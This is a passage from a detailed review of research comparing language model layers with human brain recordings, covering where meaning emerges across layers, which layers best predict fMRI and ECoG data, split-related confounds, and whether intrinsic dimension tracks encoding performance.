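| Study | Vector used | Test | Where meaning is clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Doimo and colleagues | Last token | Trained classifiers | From the peak onwards |
| Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello | Last token | Trained linear classifiers | Around the peak |
| Lad and colleagues | The word in question | Trained linear classifiers | Middle layers, then declining |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Average of all tokens | Labels of nearest neighbours | Low-dimensional layers after the peak |
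| Rizwan and colleagues | Average of all tokens or last token | Distances and trained linear classifiers | Mostly later layers |

The studies agree more about how layers represent words than about how they represent meaning. Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to identify each token from its own vector. Accuracy was lowest around the middle layers and partly recovered later. The Word Content result is similar, although that task tests for words anywhere in the sentence. Both results are evidence against the idea that a model steadily replaces information about words with information about meaning from layer to layer.

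How early a model does well on a test of meaning depends largely on how demanding the test is. Detecting a misplaced word requires less than recognizing that two differently worded sentences describe the same event, so a model could do well on the first task several layers before the second. Rizwan and colleagues compared their results with the entropy of the tokens within a prompt, not with intrinsic dimension. If Llama 3.2 peaks at a similar place to Llama-3-8B, the dip they found falls in the second half of the peak, where the two-phase account would predict some of the best results.

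### A sharp switch or a gradual change

The disagreement about meaning makes it hard to treat the peak as the point where abstraction is complete. It is more consistent with the weaker claim that a simple classifier can detect many grammatical and semantic features by the end of the peak. Some relations between sentences seem to become clear only in later layers, when the model is already computing its prediction.

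The border is not sharp on the prediction side either, except perhaps in OPT. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between their stages approximate and accept that one layer may take part in several stages. In the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), they call the scheme a hypothesis rather than a framework.

An older alternative, the *iterative inference* hypothesis, is that every layer moves the vector a little closer to the final prediction, with no distinct phases. This fits well with the steady fall in loss and the models' tolerance of missing layers. But it doesn't explain why intrinsic dimension rises and then falls, why word meaning is easiest to recover halfway through, or why prediction neurons are concentrated in the second half. The layers clearly differ in what they mainly do, even if all of them contribute to the prediction.

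"Two phases" is therefore a convenient summary of overlapping, mostly gradual changes. The number of phases researchers count depends partly on what they measure. The two-phase description leaves out the joining of word pieces in the first layers and the suppression of unlikely tokens in the last layers.

Averages over many texts could still hide sharper changes. A model might settle on "never" after "Better late than" in an early layer, but take several more layers for a harder sentence. If each token's representation changed abruptly, but at different layers for different tokens, the average curve would look gradual, as it does in Pythia. The sharp bend in OPT would then mean that most tokens change at about the same layer. Tracking individual tokens across layers could show whether each one changes gradually or abruptly.

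## Which layers best predict brain recordings

In most text-based language models, middle layers predict brain recordings best, and the output layer does worse. Any explanation of why models predict brain activity, whether or not it involves dimensionality, has to account for this pattern and allow for exceptions. The best layer varies with the model's size and family, and on some datasets it depends on how researchers split the recordings into training and test data.

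### How researchers found the pattern

Early encoding models of language used static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. In *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI* (2018), Jain and Huth instead used vectors from a recurrent language model, which reads text word by word and keeps a running summary. These vectors reflect the preceding words and predicted listeners' brain responses to stories better than static vectors did.

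*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) then compared individual layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, credits that paper with first showing that middle layers match the brain's language regions best.

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 whole models, rather than individual layers, on two fMRI datasets and one ECoG dataset. According to the survey *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), transformers predicted the recordings better than recurrent networks or static word vectors, and larger models did better than smaller ones. GPT-2 XL did best, and its score reached the noise ceiling on one dataset.

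These models differed in training data, architecture and size all at once. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, removed some of these differences by training 36 small transformers on the same Wikipedia text. The models had 4 to 12 layers and learned to predict either the next word or a masked one. 102 people read 400 separate Dutch sentences, once in an fMRI scanner and once during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The analysis used fMRI recordings from 100 of them and MEG recordings from 95.

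In every architecture, brain scores formed an inverted U across the layers. In fMRI, layers between one-half and three-quarters of the way through the model scored 0.031 higher than the input layer and 0.011 higher than the output layer. The MEG differences were 0.009 and 0.003. These numbers are small partly because single recordings are noisy. The ninth layer of a 12-layer model had an average fMRI score of 0.048, while predicting one person's responses from everyone else's gave only 0.060. The output layer therefore scores roughly a fifth lower than a typical middle layer.

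### Prediction or general features

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. They took this as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words too. Caucheteux and King found a similar relationship, with correlations of 0.57 in fMRI and 0.77 in MEG. In their estimates, a model's accuracy at predicting words contributed more to its brain score than its depth, width or amount of training.

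But their most accurate next-word models, which reached 46% accuracy, had significantly lower brain scores than some less accurate ones. Scores were highest at 32% accuracy for fMRI and 43% for MEG. Untrained models also scored above chance, with an average fMRI score of 0.019.

The timing of brain activity offers more direct evidence for prediction. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein's group reported that brain activity before a word begins carries information about that word's vector, even after they removed information that comes from which words tend to follow each other. Caucheteux and colleagues found that adding the vectors of future words improved their encoding models.

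Antonello and Huth propose that predicting words is one of many ways for a model to discover useful features of language. The brain needs such features to understand speech, so a model that has them will predict brain activity even if the brain does not predict words. On this view, information about an upcoming word can be present in the brain by accident, because features that help with one linguistic task usually help with others.

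To test this, they scored how general each of their 97 sets of language features was. For each set, they trained a small network to compress static word vectors into 20 numbers that kept the information needed to reproduce that set, then measured how well those numbers could reproduce the other sets. Generality correlated with encoding performance at 0.86, slightly more strongly than next-word prediction did.

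The difference is not statistically significant, so the correlations cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The generality score also starts from static word vectors, so it mostly measures shared information about individual words and may miss the contextual information that sets language models apart from older methods.

Other results suggest that next-word prediction does not fully explain why models match brain activity. López-Cardona and colleagues cite work by Merlin and Toneva, who controlled for word-level information and prediction accuracy and found that models still matched activity in language regions. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 1 million to 1 billion words. The model trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears in ten years,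 already came close to the maximum brain score. In their experiments, however, models that predicted words better also tended to predict brain responses better.

Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used brain recordings from 17 people who saw 180 concepts as sentences, pictures and clusters of related words. Language models predicted activity better in brain areas that responded to a concept consistently in all three formats, even where the response to language was weak. This is easier to explain with general features than with next-word prediction, since a picture has no next word. But each picture appeared with the concept's name, so all three formats included some language.

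### The argument from the last layer

Antonello and Huth also compared layers within a single model. If the brain predicts upcoming words, layers that contain more information about the next word should explain some activity that other layers cannot. In GPT-2, the last layers contain the most of this information, but some earlier layers predict brain activity better.

That is not enough to settle the matter, because predictive coding doesn't require the whole cortex to represent the next word. A few regions might match the last layer best, and an average over cortex would hide them. Antonello and Huth therefore fitted three regressions to each voxel. One used the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, which had the best average score, one used the twelfth and last layer, and one used both together. The share of variance that only the last layer explains is

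$$U_{12} = R^2_{9+12} - R^2_{9}$$

In fMRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories, Antonello and Huth found that the twelfth and last layer added nothing to the ninth layer's predictions across the cortex, while the ninth improved on the twelfth's. For example, if the ninth layer alone explains 10% of a voxel's variance, the twelfth alone explains 8%, and the two together explain 10%, then the ninth adds 2 percentage points to the twelfth and the twelfth adds none to the ninth. The last layer's average contribution was slightly negative, because its columns largely repeated those of the ninth layer and made the regression a little worse.

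They conclude that brain activity most resembles an intermediate representation that the model builds to make a prediction, rather than the prediction itself. They take this as a reason not to cite encoding models as support for predictive coding, but not as evidence against it.

The argument has a gap. The ninth layer already contains much of the model's information about the next word, so the comparison only tests whether the additional information in the last three layers improves the fit. The result would be the same if the brain predicted upcoming words about as well as the ninth layer does.

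Antonello and Huth discuss two other objections. The first is that the brain might predict something more abstract than words, such as the next idea. They find this plausible but ask its supporters for a version that data could refute. The second is that fMRI might be too slow or coarse to detect predictions.

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about late layers in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, which used faster ECoG recordings. They recorded patients listening to a podcast and focused on the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area. Layer 22 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers best predicted activity there. They then tested whether the other layers predicted activity well only because they resemble layer 22, and found that early and late layers both contributed information of their own.

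This finding is hard to compare directly with Antonello and Huth's because the model is larger, the recordings are of a different kind, and Goldstein and colleagues used PCA to reduce each layer's vectors to 50 numbers. That reduction could make late layers look more distinctive than they are, because layer 22 might contain some of the same information in directions that PCA discarded. Even if the late layers hold unique information about brain activity, that information need not be a prediction of the next word.

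### Layers, brain regions and moments in time

Some researchers make the stronger claim that successive layers correspond to successive stages of language processing in the brain. For each layer of GPT-2 XL, Goldstein and colleagues found when, relative to the start of a word, that layer best predicted brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, later layers peaked later, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and peak time. The correlation was 0.92 in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. They found no clear order in the middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, which is close to the early auditory cortex. These figures cover the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. The team published an author correction to their paper in April 2026.

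The correlations overstate the strength of the evidence. Because of the residual stream, neighbouring layers have similar vectors and tend to peak at similar times, so the 48 layers amount to far fewer than 48 independent observations. Any smooth drift in peak times across layers would give a large correlation, positive or negative. The temporal pole also had only six electrodes. Stronger evidence is that the drift goes in the same direction in three regions, and that the team found similar results with Llama 2.

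Mischler and colleagues made a related claim in *Contextual feature extraction hierarchies converge in large language models and the brain* (2024). But the correspondence between layers and brain regions is weaker in larger models. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings of people listening to the same podcast to compare four models trained on the Pile. In the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus matched earlier layers and electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus matched later ones. In the largest, with 20 billion parameters, most electrodes best matched the first quarter of the layers, regardless of region.

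The order partly reappeared when Hong and colleagues looked only at electrodes whose best layer was in the first half of the largest model. The average best layer ranged from 22% of the model's depth in the middle superior temporal gyrus to 37% in one part of Broca's area. The spread within each region was 10 to 18 percentage points, so the regions overlap heavily. The timing of the best match hardly differed between small and large models. This suggests that the order of events in the brain is robust but that no fixed set of layers corresponds to each step.

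More fundamentally, neuroscientists have no agreed sequence of language regions to compare with the layers. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) contrasts this with vision, where researchers knew the rough order of processing stages before they compared them with image networks. It cites a survey by Tremblay and Dick on how language neuroscientists define even basic regions such as Broca's and Wernicke's areas. Without an independently established order of regions, any proposed match between the sequence of layers and a sequence of regions is as much a hypothesis about the brain as a test of the model.

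### Model size and the best layer

Antonello and colleagues found that fMRI encoding performance grows with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters improves performance by about the same amount. Hong and colleagues found the same relation in ECoG for models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Scores levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did worse than smaller ones. Among the four models trained on the Pile, the largest significantly outperformed the smallest at about a third of the 160 electrodes.

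The plateau may be due to the small amount of recorded speech. The larger models kept getting better at predicting the podcast's words, but beyond a certain size they may be learning rare constructions that hardly occur in 5,000 words. In support of this, Hong and colleagues found that encoding performance rose when they used more of the recorded speech for fitting.

Larger models have longer vectors, so Hong and colleagues controlled for length by using PCA to reduce every model's vectors to 50 numbers. Scores fell considerably overall but still rose with the logarithm of model size, so longer vectors cannot be the only reason larger models do better.

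The control is imperfect because in some models a few unusually large coordinates can dominate the directions that PCA keeps. Hong and colleagues also say they computed PCA separately on the training and test data. If they fitted new directions to each set, the columns of the two sets would not correspond, which could explain part of the drop in scores.

López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different control. They compared each trained model with an untrained model of the same shape and counted only what the trained model explained beyond the untrained one. By this measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Subtracting the untrained model's score tests how much training adds at each size, whereas equalizing the number of columns tests whether larger models still do better with the same number of predictors.

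Model size also affects how far through the model the best layer falls. In the smallest of the four models trained on the Pile, encoding performance peaked about three-quarters of the way through, around layer 9 of 12. In the largest, most electrodes had their best match in the first quarter, which is the first 11 of 44 layers. The best layer is therefore at a similar absolute depth in both. Hong and colleagues suggest that large models first build rich, abstract features, using no more layers than small models do, and then enter a second phase that is less like what the brain does. They add that large models may simply underuse their later layers.

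The best layer also depends on the model family. Antonello and colleagues found that OPT models predicted brain recordings best about three-quarters of the way through their layers, whereas LLaMA models peaked fairly early and then declined slowly. They suggest that LLaMA's larger training set could explain the difference.

*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) reports the same pattern in conversation. The study used fMRI recordings of seven Japanese speakers who talked with someone outside the scanner. In its main model, a Japanese version of Llama 3.1, the average prediction score across the cortex rose from the early layers and peaked at intermediate ones, both when people spoke and when they listened. Giving the model more of the preceding conversation raised the scores.

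Some regions did not follow this curve. Scores in sensorimotor areas stayed high across the layers while people spoke. Scores in the primary auditory cortex rose again over the last tenth of the layers while people listened. Nakagi and colleagues found that utterance length contributed more to the scores in the primary auditory cortex than the other features they tested, so the late rise may reflect the amount of speech rather than its meaning.

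| Study | Recording | Model | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucheteux and King | fMRI and MEG, reading | 36 small transformers | Middle layers |
| Antonello and Huth | fMRI, stories | GPT-2 Small and Medium | 60 to 80% of depth |
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI, stories | OPT | About 75% of depth |
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI, stories | LLaMA | Relatively early, then slow decline |
| Goldstein and colleagues | ECoG, podcast | GPT-2 XL | Layer 22 of 48 in the inferior frontal gyrus |
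| Hong and colleagues | ECoG, podcast | Four models trained on the Pile | About 75% of depth in the smallest, mostly the first 25% in the largest |
| Nakagi and colleagues | fMRI, conversation | Japanese Llama 3.1 | Intermediate layers |

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies they reviewed generally support an advantage for intermediate layers. The clearest exceptions involve speech and video rather than text. In the speech model Whisper, scores rose steadily with depth, probably because the researchers used only its encoder, which has no prediction phase of its own. In some video models, scores fell from the early layers onwards. The review sorts studies by whether they agree with the hypothesis and does not combine their numbers. The studies are also not fully independent, because five of the 25 used fMRI data that Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. Results on that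 dataset depend heavily on the choice of test data.

### What a high score can hide

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In the Pereira data, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can therefore score well by using information about which passage a sentence belongs to.

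To show how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built features that contained no information about language. The features gave sentences close together in a passage similar vectors, and sentences from different passages vectors at right angles. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. They also accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the Pereira data, over 50% in the ECoG data and nearly all of it in the third dataset, where five people listened to stories.

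When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages or stories instead, the artificial features' score fell to zero, as expected. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above zero. On this better test, models that read from left to right no longer consistently outperformed recurrent networks or models that read in both directions. Static word vectors still did worse than models that use context.

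The choice of split had just as large an effect on which layers predicted best. In the Pereira data, random splits favoured the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL, while holding out whole passages favoured the intermediate ones. The correlation between the two layer profiles was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens of a sentence. Random splits hid the middle-layer pattern in this dataset, so the pattern is not a product of them. But the stricter test did not produce it in every dataset. In the ECoG data, the best layers were intermediate but on the early side, and in the story data the early layers did best.

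Most of the evidence for middle layers does not have this flaw. Antonello and Huth tested on separate stories, and Hong and colleagues held out continuous stretches of the podcast. However, Hosseini and colleagues followed the procedure of Schrimpf and colleagues on the Pereira data, so their estimate of how much training a model needs is less reliable.

Held-out passages do not remove every confound. Hadidi and colleagues found that word position and the rate at which words arrive predict brain activity about as well as trained language models on these datasets. These two features fully accounted for the scores of *untrained* models. An untrained transformer still has information about position and how many words it has received, which probably also helps explain why Caucheteux and King's untrained models scored above chance. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi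 et al., 2024) had already argued against over-relying on brain scores.

Position and word rate are unlikely to cause the middle-layer peak. Surface details such as sentence length tend to be easiest to recover from early layers, so these confounds should raise early scores the most. The drift at the start of a scan, which Antonello and colleagues corrected for, also favoured early layers. Removing such effects should make the middle-layer peak clearer.

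The meanings of individual words are harder to set aside, because they are part of language. Nakagi and colleagues removed all the information about word identity that a linear classifier could find in their model's vectors. This cut the brain score by 86% for speaking and 79% for listening at the first layer, and by 42% and 34% at layer 13, near the peak. Much of what even the middle layers predict may therefore come from which words people use, although more than half of the score at layer 13 remains after this information is removed.

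Removing parts of speech or the purpose of an utterance, such as asking a question, also lowered the scores, but by less. This ranking partly depends on the method, because the feature sets ranged from 6 to 1,000 columns, and removing more columns can delete more of the vector regardless of what those columns represent. The features also overlap, since a short reply such as "yes" differs from a question in its words, length and purpose.

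*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) argues that good predictions are not enough to show that a model and a brain work alike. It sets four tests, and none of the models passed any of them. A model's vectors have to predict brain activity better than strict controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy selectively when a relevant feature is removed, and come close to the agreement between one brain recording and another. The controls include random features of the same size and the model's own vectors shifted in time.

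This result is less damaging than it sounds. Of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test, 378 came from a single MEG dataset, and only 35 of the 414 had a positive correlation between predicted and measured activity before any control. Because the test so rarely predicted brain activity, it cannot reveal much about why models do. On the podcast recordings, where Hong and colleagues obtained clearly positive scores, even one listener's brain data failed Jia's similarity test when used as a model of another listener's.

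The controls are still useful for comparing layers. Shifting a layer's vectors in time preserves their dimensionality and the similarity between neighbouring vectors, but the vectors no longer match the words the person was hearing. The difference between the layer's real and shifted scores would then show how much of its real score comes from the text.

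## Whether dimensionality follows brain prediction from layer to layer

If the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension are the ones most like the brain, a model's encoding performance should rise and fall with intrinsic dimension from layer to layer, and both should peak at about the same depth. Two studies of people listening to English podcasts found roughly this pattern, but a third, of people listening to an audiobook in English, Mandarin or French, did not.

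### The first comparison

Cheng and Antonello used fMRI recordings of three people, each of whom had listened to about 20 hours of stories. They calculated the encoding performance of every layer in three OPT models and in Pythia-6.9B. They then correlated it, across layers, with three measures of dimensionality:

| Measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (GRIDE) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
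| Directions for 99% of the variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

In Pythia-6.9B, the participation ratio does not follow brain prediction because it generally rises from layer to layer instead of peaking. A few unusually large coordinates may obscure the pattern in the rest of the vector.

The 99% count, however, follows brain prediction across layers about as well as intrinsic dimension does, and better in OPT-13B. The brain data are therefore not enough to establish intrinsic dimension as the right measure. In their later paper, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello prefer it partly because the linear measures correlated poorly with how well probes could recover meaning from a layer. That is a reason to think intrinsic dimension is easier to interpret, but it is not evidence of a better fit to brain recordings.

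### Nine models and two kinds of recording

The later paper, from 2026, adds two more Pythia models, three speech models and a second kind of recording, ECoG. The fMRI data come from the same three people. For the test, they heard one story ten times and two others five times each, and the researchers averaged the responses to reduce noise. The ECoG data are the podcast recordings from Zada and colleagues' nine patients.

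Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello measured intrinsic dimension on separate text and audio, not on the stories that the participants heard. They used 10,000 passages of 20 words from the Pile for the language models, and 10,000 audiobook clips of up to 20 seconds for the speech models. They wanted the measure to describe what a layer does with language in general. Using separate data also means that a peculiarity of the stories cannot have shaped both the dimensionality curve and the brain-prediction curve.

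They compared intrinsic dimension with surprisal to test whether brain activity matches layers that are good at predicting the next word. If it does, layers with lower surprisal should have higher encoding performance, and the correlation between the two should be close to −1. The table shows rank correlations across the layers of each model. Correlations in italics were not significant at the 5% level.

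| Model | fMRI: intrinsic dimension | fMRI: surprisal | ECoG: intrinsic dimension | ECoG: surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.90 | −0.62 | 0.97 | *−0.15* |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.97 | −0.41 |
| OPT-13B | 0.85 | −0.83 | 0.82 | −0.53 |
| Pythia-160M | *0.33* | *0.33* | 0.83 | −0.61 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | *−0.39* | 0.88 | −0.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.94 | *−0.27* | 0.88 | *0.33* |
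| WavLM-base | *−0.14* | 0.85 | *0.21* | *−0.09* |
| WavLM-large | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Whisper-large | 0.97 | −0.98 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

For the language models, the correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction across layers is at least 0.82 in 11 of 12 cases. The exception is Pythia-160M on fMRI. This model has only 12 layers, so a few layers changing rank can alter the correlation a lot, but OPT-125M also has 12 layers and its correlation is 0.90.

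The relationship is less consistent in the speech models. In WavLM-base, intrinsic dimension does not follow brain scores across layers in either kind of recording. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello attribute this to the model's low-level similarity to the auditory cortex, which responds to sound rather than meaning.

Some of these figures are slightly uncertain, though not enough to affect the overall pattern. An appendix gives different fMRI correlations for four of the models, including 0.84 instead of 0.97 for Whisper and 0.02 instead of −0.14 for WavLM-base. Halving or doubling GRIDE's neighbourhood size changed most of the correlations very little, although halving it lowered OPT-125M's fMRI correlation from 0.90 to 0.69.

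Surprisal does about as well as intrinsic dimension for OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Whisper on fMRI, and for Whisper on ECoG. It does much worse for the two larger Pythia models on fMRI and for the OPT models on ECoG. In WavLM-large, it has the wrong sign, because layers with less information about the next word predict the brain better.

But surprisal was unlikely to correlate with encoding performance more strongly than dimensionality does. Surprisal falls from each layer to the next in these language models, and a rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so surprisal has the same correlation with encoding performance as the layer number does, with the sign reversed. That correlation is strong when encoding performance rises through most of the model, as in OPT on fMRI, and weak when performance peaks near the middle.

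The comparison is good evidence against the idea that a layer matches the brain better the more information it contains about the next word. It does not show that intrinsic dimension tracks the match with the brain better than any other quantity that peaks in the middle layers.

A regression on both intrinsic dimension and surprisal has the same limitation. On fMRI, encoding performance rose by 0.63 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intrinsic dimension, and surprisal added nothing ($p = 0.99$). On ECoG, the coefficients were 0.97 for intrinsic dimension and 0.26 for surprisal, both significant. The surprisal coefficient is positive, so at a given intrinsic dimension, layers that were worse at predicting the next word predicted the brain slightly better.

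Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also pooled the layers of all nine models, after dividing each intrinsic dimension by the logarithm of the model's vector length. The resulting values had a correlation with encoding performance of 0.72 for fMRI (0.76 in one figure caption) and 0.43 for ECoG. Much of the weakness on ECoG was due to the speech models. For the six language models alone, the correlations were 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG.

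### Why two humped curves correlate easily

These correlations look stronger than they are. The argument here is the author's own, not one taken from the studies.

Suppose one quantity has the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 across nine layers, and another has 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2. They peak at different layers and may be unrelated, but their correlation is 0.74. Almost any two curves that rise and then fall will correlate if their peaks are reasonably close.

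Neighbouring layers have similar vectors and tend to get similar scores, so a fair test of the correlation would estimate how often two smooth curves match this well by chance. A common test instead shuffles one set of values many times and counts how often the shuffled values correlate as strongly as the real ones. That test would give a $p$-value of about 0.02 here, because nine numbers in random order hardly ever form a hump, but it is the wrong comparison because shuffling removes the smoothness.

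Statisticians who work with time series have a rough correction for this problem. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations between neighbouring values within each curve, then $N$ layers are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N \, \frac{1 - r_1 r_2}{1 + r_1 r_2}$$

independent observations. With 24 layers and neighbour correlations of 0.8 in both curves, this comes to about five. The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level then rises from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9. The formula assumes curves without an overall trend, so it is only a guide, but it shows how large the effect can be.

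Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello calculated their $p$-values with a permutation test but do not specify what they shuffled. Their results look like those of a test that treats every layer as independent. Among the models with 24 layers, they mark a correlation of −0.39 as not significant and one of −0.41 as significant, and the usual threshold for 24 independent observations lies between the two. If they did shuffle individual layers, the test does not account for the similarity between neighbouring layers, and the $p$-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

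We also learn little from a strong correlation except that the two curves peak at nearby layers. In OPT-1.3B, intrinsic dimension peaks at layer 15 and fMRI encoding performance at layer 17. Two curves that rise and fall in straight lines around those peaks have a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the real curves, so the position of the peaks is enough to explain the whole correlation in this model.

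### Where the curves peak

The more informative question is therefore whether the peaks move together from one model to another. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello give these positions:

| Model | Number of layers | Intrinsic dimension peak | fMRI peak | ECoG peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
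| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| WavLM-base | 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| WavLM-large | 24 | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Whisper-large | 32 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the brain peak is within two layers of the intrinsic dimension peak. The exception is OPT-13B, where the gap is four layers, although the paper's text has five. A few positions also differ by a layer elsewhere in the paper. For example, Pythia-160M's intrinsic dimension peak is at layer 3 in the check on neighbourhood size.

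The match is less impressive in the 12-layer models, where two layers are a large share of the depth. But the peaks of intrinsic dimension range from a third of the way through Pythia-160M to over 90% of the way through Whisper's encoder, and the peaks in brain prediction shift with them. Across the nine models in the table, the rank correlation between the positions of the two peaks, each taken as a share of the model's depth, is about 0.90 for fMRI and 0.87 for ECoG.

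Each model contributes only one pair of peak positions, so this comparison doesn't assume that neighbouring layers are independent. It is the best correlational evidence that the two curves are related, because the peaks would not shift together across models if all models simply tended to peak in the middle.

The nine models are not independent either. They come from four families, and most of the variation in where they peak is between families. Pythia peaks early, OPT later and the larger speech models near the end. Other differences between the families, such as their training data, could move both the peak in intrinsic dimension and the peak in brain prediction. Among the OPT models, OPT-125M has the latest peak in intrinsic dimension relative to its depth but the earliest peak in fMRI prediction.

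A better test would compare each model's encoding performance with the intrinsic dimension of other models of the same depth, such as OPT-1.3B, Pythia-410M and WavLM-large, which all have 24 layers. If a model's own intrinsic dimension fits its brain scores better than the other models' do, the match must involve more than both curves rising and then falling smoothly across layers. The peak positions suggest that this would be true of these three models, but they don't show how well the rest of the curves would fit.

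### Differences between brain areas

An average over the whole cortex could hide areas that follow a different curve. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello therefore calculated the correlation between intrinsic dimension and encoding performance separately for every voxel and electrode. For OPT-1.3B and one fMRI participant, the analysis covered more than 95,000 voxels.

The third of voxels that the model predicted best, with an encoding performance of at least 0.2, lie mostly in frontal and temporal areas that process language. Their average correlation with intrinsic dimension was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best-predicted quarter of the electrodes. Both values are lower than the correlations for the averaged curves, probably because the curve for a single voxel or electrode is noisier.

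The main exception is the area around the primary auditory cortex. OPT-1.3B predicts voxels there fairly well, but the layers that predict them best are not the ones with a high intrinsic dimension. Cheng and Antonello had already found the same exception. The auditory cortex responds to features of the sound itself, so a language model probably predicts its activity from simple properties correlated with the sound, such as when words occur and how long they are.

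Across all voxels, the better the model predicted a voxel, the more closely that voxel's scores tracked intrinsic dimension from layer to layer (rank correlation 0.58 for this participant, 0.56 for the electrodes). Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that high encoding performance goes with abstraction. Noise could produce the same pattern, because random error in a voxel with a weak signal scrambles its scores across layers and lowers their correlation with any other curve, whatever the voxel responds to.

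The auditory cortex is harder to explain this way, because the model predicts its activity well but the prediction scores still don't follow intrinsic dimension. This exception supports the abstraction account, under which the scores should follow intrinsic dimension only in areas that process meaning. It also shows that layers with a high intrinsic dimension aren't simply easier to fit to any brain signal.

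The pattern is much weaker in some other models. In well-predicted voxels, the average correlation was 0.20 to 0.33 for Pythia-160M, depending on the participant, and negative for WavLM-base in all three participants, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for Whisper.

### Growth during training

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, using eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. Intrinsic dimension and encoding performance grew at similar rates. Across all layers and checkpoints, the two had a correlation of 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG. They credit AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) with the earlier finding that encoding performance grows during training.

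Correlations like these are hard to avoid when two things grow at the same time, even if neither causes the other. For example, a child's height and vocabulary would correlate strongly over a decade. During training, a model's surprisal falls and many of its abilities improve, so several other measures would probably correlate with encoding performance too.

The position of the peak is better evidence here too. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension changes during training and ends up at or next to the layer that best predicts brain activity. The architecture alone cannot explain this. The evidence would be stronger if the two peaks had moved together throughout training, but Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello claim only that they eventually end up in the same place.

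### A contrary result in three languages

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* (49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French). Each version lasts just over an hour and a half. They averaged the signal within each of 416 brain regions, 16 of them below the cortex, and fitted a separate regression for each region and person.

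Their main model was multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers and was trained to fill in masked words. It reads text in both directions, so a word's vector can also reflect the words after it. For each word, they gave the model only the sentence containing it, about 15 words on average.

The model predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages. Across the whole brain, the middle layers predicted activity best. Yang and colleagues call this profile "U-shaped", but it is an inverted U. Surprisal fell gradually and then dropped sharply at the last layer, while intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither measure explains why the middle layers predict the brain best. They base this on the shapes of the curves and give no correlation coefficient in their results.

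They also found that the choice of layer made little difference. For most pairs of layers in multilingual BERT, the scores did not differ significantly in the great majority of regions. In GPT-2, which they tested on the English recordings, 61 of the 66 pairs showed no significant difference in any region, and the other five differed in one region each.

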